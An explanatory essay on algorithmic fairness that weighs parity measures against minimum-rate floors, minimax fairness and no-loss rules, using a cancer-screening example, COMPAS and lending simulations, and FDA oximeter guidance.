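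An organisation may also have duties other than equal treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, about how a system treats one person relative to another, from non-comparative ones. If a teacher marks one pupil's essay carefully and another's carelessly, the second pupil has both kinds of complaint. Marking both carelessly removes the comparative complaint but gives the first pupil a non-comparative one. The deontic view therefore explains why a gap can be wrong, but it doesn't show that levelling down is the right remedy.

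### Judging by harm instead

Thomsen rejects parity altogether, using hospital cases in which a program tells malignant tumours from benign ones. Any mistake is bad for the patient, because untreated cancer kills and treatment has severe side effects.

In one case, half of the tumours in one group are malignant, compared with a fifth in the other, so even a perfect program would diagnose cancer at different rates in the two groups. With 100 patients in each group, equalising the rates would require at least 30 wrong diagnoses. In another case, a program is 99% accurate for one group and 95% accurate for the other, and nobody can improve the lower figure. Making the accuracy equal would then mean misdiagnosing four more people in every hundred in the first group.

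In the last case, the program is equally accurate for both groups, but it makes more false alarms in one and misses more cancers in the other. Missed cancers are fatal only in the group with more false alarms. Changing that group's results to equalize the balance of errors would give it fewer false alarms but more deaths from missed cancers, without helping anyone in the other group.

The cases show that parity is not always worth pursuing, but they do not establish Thomsen's conclusion that a lack of parity is never what makes a system discriminatory. A consideration can matter in some circumstances and not in others. A defender of parity could say, for example, that unequal accuracy is wrong only when someone could have prevented it, which would exclude the case with accuracies of 99% and 95%.

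Thomsen's reply to committed egalitarians is stronger. Egalitarians care about how well people's whole lives go, which a parity measure may not reflect. If a program works better for one group, parity gives as much reason to worsen that group's service when its members are poor and often ill as when they are rich, but egalitarians would see a great difference between the two cases.

Thomsen proposes to judge systems by the harm they cause. If retraining could improve accuracy for the worse-served group without making anyone else worse off, failing to retrain harms that group. If nothing could improve it, the gap does not harm that group in this way. When one group's gain requires another's loss, decision-makers should consider who would suffer more from an error, which is often people whom society has already disadvantaged.

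Thomsen also counts stigma and loss of trust as harms, such as those that would arise if a hospital diagnosed one group with software and the other by tossing coins. On this view, developers should promote equality until the harm from lost accuracy outweighs the reduction in these other harms. This could justify worsening one group's service, but only because the other group gains something. The view is hard to apply because a developer would have to compare humiliation with missed tumours, and Thomsen admits that developers will often lack the information to minimise harm.

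### Using a gap as a warning

The levelling-down objection has much less force against people who use a performance gap only to find problems. Kuppler and colleagues hold that everyone has the same claim to an accurate prediction, and that how to decide who gets a good is a separate question, which may depend on need, desert, equality or efficiency. Their standard, "error fairness", requires that prediction errors have no systematic relationship with any characteristic of the people concerned, even left-handedness. They treat it as an ideal to check systems against, since no real system will meet it perfectly. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* adds that developers should use fairness measures to detect bias, not to constrain their choice of model.

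Real systems always depart from the ideal distribution, whatever that is, and Hertweck and colleagues also treat group measures as a test of whether these departures fall more heavily on some groups. Someone who investigates a gap and finds nothing to repair has no reason to make the better-served group worse off.

A test meant to warn of unfairness can still miss problems. To check for error fairness, Kuppler and colleagues suggest a regression that predicts each person's error from their characteristics. For yes-or-no outcomes, they suggest measuring the error as the estimated risk minus the actual result. The hospital's original program would pass this test despite its gap in recall, because its risk estimates are correct. On their account, the gap therefore concerns whether the decisions are just, not whether the predictions are fair.

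Thomsen's tumour example shows the opposite problem, where diagnosis rates differ between groups only because disease rates do. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* points out that definitions of algorithmic bias often presuppose a particular theory of distributive justice. Treating a gap as a reason to investigate requires the weaker assumption that gaps often have causes worth fixing.

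The objection becomes strong again if a manager or regulator sets a maximum gap. Developers then have to reduce the gap below that limit whatever the investigation finds, and the easiest way may be to make the system worse for the better-served group.

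## What could be required instead of equal performance?

A regulator or manager could require a minimum level of performance for every group, or tell developers to make the worst-served group's result as good as possible. Under either rule, making a better-served group worse off achieves nothing unless it helps another group. Someone still has to choose which harm to measure and how high to set any minimum.

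### A minimum rate for every group

The 2023 critique proposed the minimum rate constraint, which requires every group to reach at least a set level on a chosen rate, such as recall, precision or selection rate. If the rate is recall and the floor is m, the developer looks for the model that maximises

P(Ŷ = Y) subject to P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = s) ≥ m for every group s

When the system can use a separate threshold for each group and nothing limits the number of positive decisions, the developer can solve this one group at a time. Each group starts at its most accurate threshold. If its recall is already at least m, the developer keeps that threshold, because any other would be less accurate. If its recall is too low, the developer lowers the threshold until recall reaches m. Changing one group's threshold doesn't affect another group's recall, so no group's recall falls.

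Suppose the hospital in the screening example requires at least 80% recall in each group. Group A already has 90%, so its threshold stays the same. Group B has 60%, so the hospital must find 20 more of its cancers by flagging 50 of the 75 people at 40% risk. Since their risks are identical, it would have to choose them by lot. Of these 50 people, 20 have cancer and 30 do not, so the change adds a net 10 errors.

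| Rule | Recall, A | Recall, B | Missed cases | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal recall at 60% | 60% | 60% | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Floor of 80% | 90% | 80% | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Equal recall at 90% | 90% | 90% | 20 | 105 | 125 |

The floor reduces accuracy by the same amount as levelling down did, but the hospital misses 50 fewer cancers. The floor also leaves a 10-point gap, which would fail a strict parity measure.

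The extra detections come with extra false alarms. Group B's precision falls from 75% to 62%, so if the hospital also required 70% precision for every group, no threshold for B could meet both floors. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this trade-off, describing levelling up as deliberately producing more false positives for disadvantaged groups and paying for the additional follow-ups. Better data can sometimes raise recall without adding false alarms.

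They demonstrated the method on the Adult census data. They varied the thresholds for men and women and discarded every model that another model beat on both accuracy and fairness. When fairness meant equal selection rates (parity), men's rate kept falling as the gap narrowed. When it meant a higher minimum selection rate, women's rate rose until it matched men's, and then both rose together. For any size of gap, some minimum rate will make the gap at least that small, but this usually loses more accuracy than a parity method. A compromise raised women's rate only as far as the parity method had and left men's unchanged. This was more accurate than the parity method but left a gap.

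These results come from the data used to fit the thresholds, because noise in fresh data would have blurred the curves. They do not show whether a floor would hold for new people. The example shows how the method works and how much accuracy it loses. It does not show that anyone would be better off, because nobody gains anything from a prediction that their income is high.

### Making the worst result as good as possible

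Minimax fairness selects the model whose highest group error is as low as possible, so it doesn't require a threshold set in advance. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) applied the idea to classification, and *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) gave an algorithm and proved that it converges.

The algorithm is a game between two players, a "regulator" and a "learner". Each group k has a weight λₖ, which starts as its share of the data. In every round, the learner trains a model to minimize the weighted sum of group errors, Σ λₖεₖ, where εₖ is the error for group k. The regulator then multiplies each group's weight by exp(ηεₖ), where η is the step size. Groups with high errors gain weight relative to the rest, so the next model fits them better. The final system picks at random among all the models trained.

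With K groups, ln K/(2ε²) rounds of training are enough to bring the worst group's error within ε of the lowest possible value. For four groups and a margin of one percentage point, this takes about 6,900 rounds. The guarantee assumes that the learner finds the best model in every round. This is realistic for linear regression but not for minimising the number of wrong yes-or-no decisions, where the method is only a sensible approximation.

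Minimax fairness requires the available model whose highest group error is lowest. No group does worse under this model than under an available model that gives every group the same error, e, because the minimax model's highest group error can't exceed e. If the minimax model gives some group an error below e, the equal-error model makes that group worse off than it needs to be.

Diana and colleagues found a large difference between minimax and equal-error models on COMPAS, a set of arrest records from Broward County, Florida, where the task was to predict reoffending within two years. They protected groups defined by race and by sex at the same time. The minimax model's highest group error was about 32.5%, and some groups had errors as low as 29.5%. Equalising the errors raised them to between 38% and 39% for every group, including the one with the highest error under the minimax model.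 These figures are again for the training data.

Minimax's guarantee is relative to equal errors, not to the original model, so a better-served group can still end up with a much higher error than it started with. On data about crime in US communities, the highest group error ended just under 0.02 (mean squared error), while the error for mostly white communities rose from 0.005 to nearly the same level.

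Several models can tie for the lowest worst-group error, and some of them may have higher error than necessary on the other groups. Martinez and colleagues therefore choose only among models on the Pareto frontier. When there are two groups, the model they choose also has the smallest gap of any on the frontier, so it narrows the gap as far as possible without levelling down. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, go further and minimise the second-highest group error among the tied models, then the third-highest, and so on.

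A relaxed version of minimax minimises overall error while keeping every group's error below a ceiling. Raising the ceiling slightly can sometimes reduce overall error a lot. The ceiling can also apply to one kind of mistake. A ceiling on missed cases is equivalent to a minimum rate, since missing at most 20% of cases is the same as finding at least 80%. On the COMPAS dataset, a model that predicts nobody will reoffend has no false positives and an overall error of 44%. Allowing a false positive rate of up to 5% in each group cut the overall error to 39%.

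### The harm has to be the right one

Minimax fairness on total error would change nothing in the screening example. The original program makes 50 errors among the 230 people in group A (22%) and 60 among the 255 in group B (24%). Its 50% threshold already gives each group the lowest possible error, so B's recall would stay at 60%. Raising B's recall to 80% would raise B's error to 27%, which would violate minimax fairness.

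Applying minimax to missed cancers instead can produce too many false alarms, because the hospital could bring both groups' miss rates to zero by flagging all 485 people, 285 of whom are healthy. A floor on recall avoids both results because the hospital can pursue accuracy once every group has reached the floor.

### Ruling out any loss

Another possible rule is that the intervention may not lower any group's performance. If r is the protected rate, r(new) ≥ r(old) must hold for every group. This rule is stricter than what Martinez and colleagues call "no unnecessary harm", which lets one group lose if another gains.

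The rule works well as a safeguard against levelling down, but the original system always passes it, so it needs to be combined with a floor or another goal. Whether a change passes also depends on which measure the rule protects. In the screening example, the 80% floor passes if the hospital protects recall but fails if it protects accuracy, because group B's errors rise from 60 to 70.

When resources are scarce, the rule protects whatever advantage a group already has. With exactly 210 scans, the hospital could not move any from group A to group B. That is hard to defend if group A received its share through an earlier injustice. The rule makes most sense when serving one group well takes nothing from anyone else.

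### Who sets the floor, and what about gaps above it?

Critics can object that setting a minimum rate merely hides a moral judgement in a number. A company could also choose a minimum that its product already meets. In the screening example, a minimum of 60% would not require any change.

Mittelstadt and colleagues reply that people should make this judgement openly for each use. If parity is required instead, the software still sets a level, but without anyone having discussed it. In *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) point out that developers and the people they work with often already have to agree on an acceptable overall recall for a cancer test. They could similarly agree on an acceptable recall for each group.

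The number of added errors can inform the choice. Between 60% and 90%, each extra point of recall for group B adds half an error. To go above 90%, the hospital would have to start flagging people at 10% risk in both groups, and each extra point would add eight errors per group. This increase is a good reason to consider stopping at 90%, though the hospital must still decide how many false alarms it will accept to find one more cancer. The objection still applies if the developer makes that decision alone.

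Egalitarians may object that large gaps can remain above the floor. If group A's recall rose to 99% while group B's stayed at 80%, the hospital would still comply. Supporters of the sufficiency view may accept this if 80% is enough. Others can raise the floor, which in the example closes the gap at 90%, or keep measuring the gap as a prompt to look for improvements. These replies are weaker when people compete for places. An applicant's chance of a job depends on how the employer treats the other applicants, so a minimum selection rate for one group can leave another group's unfair advantage in place.

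### Small groups and legal limits

A performance floor is hard to check for a small group. Suppose a group's true recall is exactly 80% and the hospital measures it on 50 known cases. In about 95% of such checks, the measured recall would fall between 69% and 91%. With 5,000 cases, the range would be 79% to 81%. A small group could therefore appear to meet the floor when its true recall is below it. The hospital could demand strong evidence that recall exceeds the floor, but the developer would then have to collect more cases or aim well above the floor and accept more false alarms.

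Minimax fairness has the same weakness, because the size of the smallest group largely determines how far the worst group error on new data may differ from the worst in training. The lexicographic version is even more fragile. In a three-group example by Diana and colleagues, slightly misjudging the worst error raises the lowest group error from zero to about 25%, and they had to devise a looser definition to avoid this. Parity is also affected by noise, since a gap is the difference between two estimates and either can be wrong.

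Separate thresholds also conflict with laws that bar lenders from basing decisions on race or gender. Minimax training can help because it needs group labels only during training, not when the model makes decisions. But in their experiments, Diana and colleagues included the labels among the model's inputs, so their results do not show how well the method works without them. Using a single model for everyone also brings back trade-offs between groups that separate models would remove. A floor that is easy to reach with separate thresholds may then require a loss for another group, or be impossible to reach.

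### When there are not enough places

Floors look most attractive when a hospital can order more scans. If the number of scans is fixed, raising one group's selection rate means lowering another's. Goethals and colleagues proved that if the number of positive decisions is fixed, and selecting more of a group always reduces the harm to it, then minimizing the worst-off group's harm makes harm equal across groups. If any places were unused, the institution could give them to the worst-off group. If one group were still better off than another, the institution could move places from the better-off group to the worse-off one. The worst-off group's harm can therefore be reduced until every place is filled and harm is equal.

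With 210 scans, the highest floor the hospital can guarantee is therefore 72%, which is also the recall each group would get if the hospital used every scan and kept recall equal. A floor of 70% would give group A 75% recall and group B 70%. The hospital would need at least 244 scans to guarantee a floor of 80%. So supporters of parity and supporters of floors would recommend the same thing if both wanted to do as much as possible for the worst-served group.

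More capacity can ease the conflict. With the same 210 scans, equal recall at 72% means finding six fewer cancers than the original program did. About 13 extra scans would raise recall to 75% in both groups and find as many cancers as before. Goethals and colleagues note that adding resources for the worse-served group is often politically easier than taking them from another group.

When the number of selected people stayed the same, equalising recall lowered precision by at most 1.4 percentage points across six datasets, averaged over selection rates from 1% to 100%. Equalising selection rates lowered it by up to 6.9 points. These averages include very high selection rates, where almost everyone gets a place and fairness can reduce precision very little, so an institution should look at the loss for its own number of places.

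### What happens after the decisions

Decisions also change the people they affect. For example, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) models a lender that applies the same thresholds again after one round of such changes. The lender balances its own losses against fairness, defined as either helping the group with the highest rejection rate or equalising rejection rates across groups. In the model, putting more weight on equality can lower a group's acceptance rate, but putting more weight on helping the worst-off group never does.

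One simulation used US credit data on Black and white borrowers to model 500,000 loan applicants. Repaying raised an applicant's credit score by 75 points, defaulting lowered it by 150 and being turned down lowered it by 50. When the lender gave a small weight to helping the worst-off group, it accepted more Black applicants, and its later losses fell because those who repaid became safer customers. The minimum score for white applicants stayed near 600. When the lender pursued equality instead, that minimum rose to as much as 700. The lender then lost more on white applicants, who were the majority, than it gained on Black applicants, so under this approach its later losses were lowest when it gave equality no weight.

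The benefit grew with the reward for repayment. When repayment added 37.5 points, every fairness weight below about 0.09 (on a scale from 0 to 1) was a poor choice, because some higher weight was better for one side and no worse for the other. When repayment added 150 points, the same was true of every weight below about 0.27.

But a lender can gain without borrowers gaining. In an extreme case where scores could only fall, a lender judged by accuracy did better by accepting more Black applicants, because some defaulted and it could then correctly reject them. Valdrighi and colleagues also rely on separate thresholds and follow only one round of changes. Their model favours helping the worst-off over equalising when loans improve borrowers' prospects, but it does not establish a general rule.

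### An official standard for oximeters

Regulators also have to choose between setting performance levels for each group and limiting the gaps between groups. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood, and some models read too high in people with darker skin, which delayed treatment during the COVID-19 pandemic. The US Food and Drug Administration responded with new recommendations for testing these devices in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft that does not bind manufacturers.

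The FDA's announcement refers to updated performance criteria and to clinical data that demonstrate "comparable performance across skin pigmentations". Requiring comparable performance limits only the gap between groups, so patients also need a minimum level of accuracy. Even with both requirements, a manufacturer whose device exceeded the minimum for people with light skin could narrow the gap by letting their readings become less accurate. A rule that no group may lose accuracy would prevent that.
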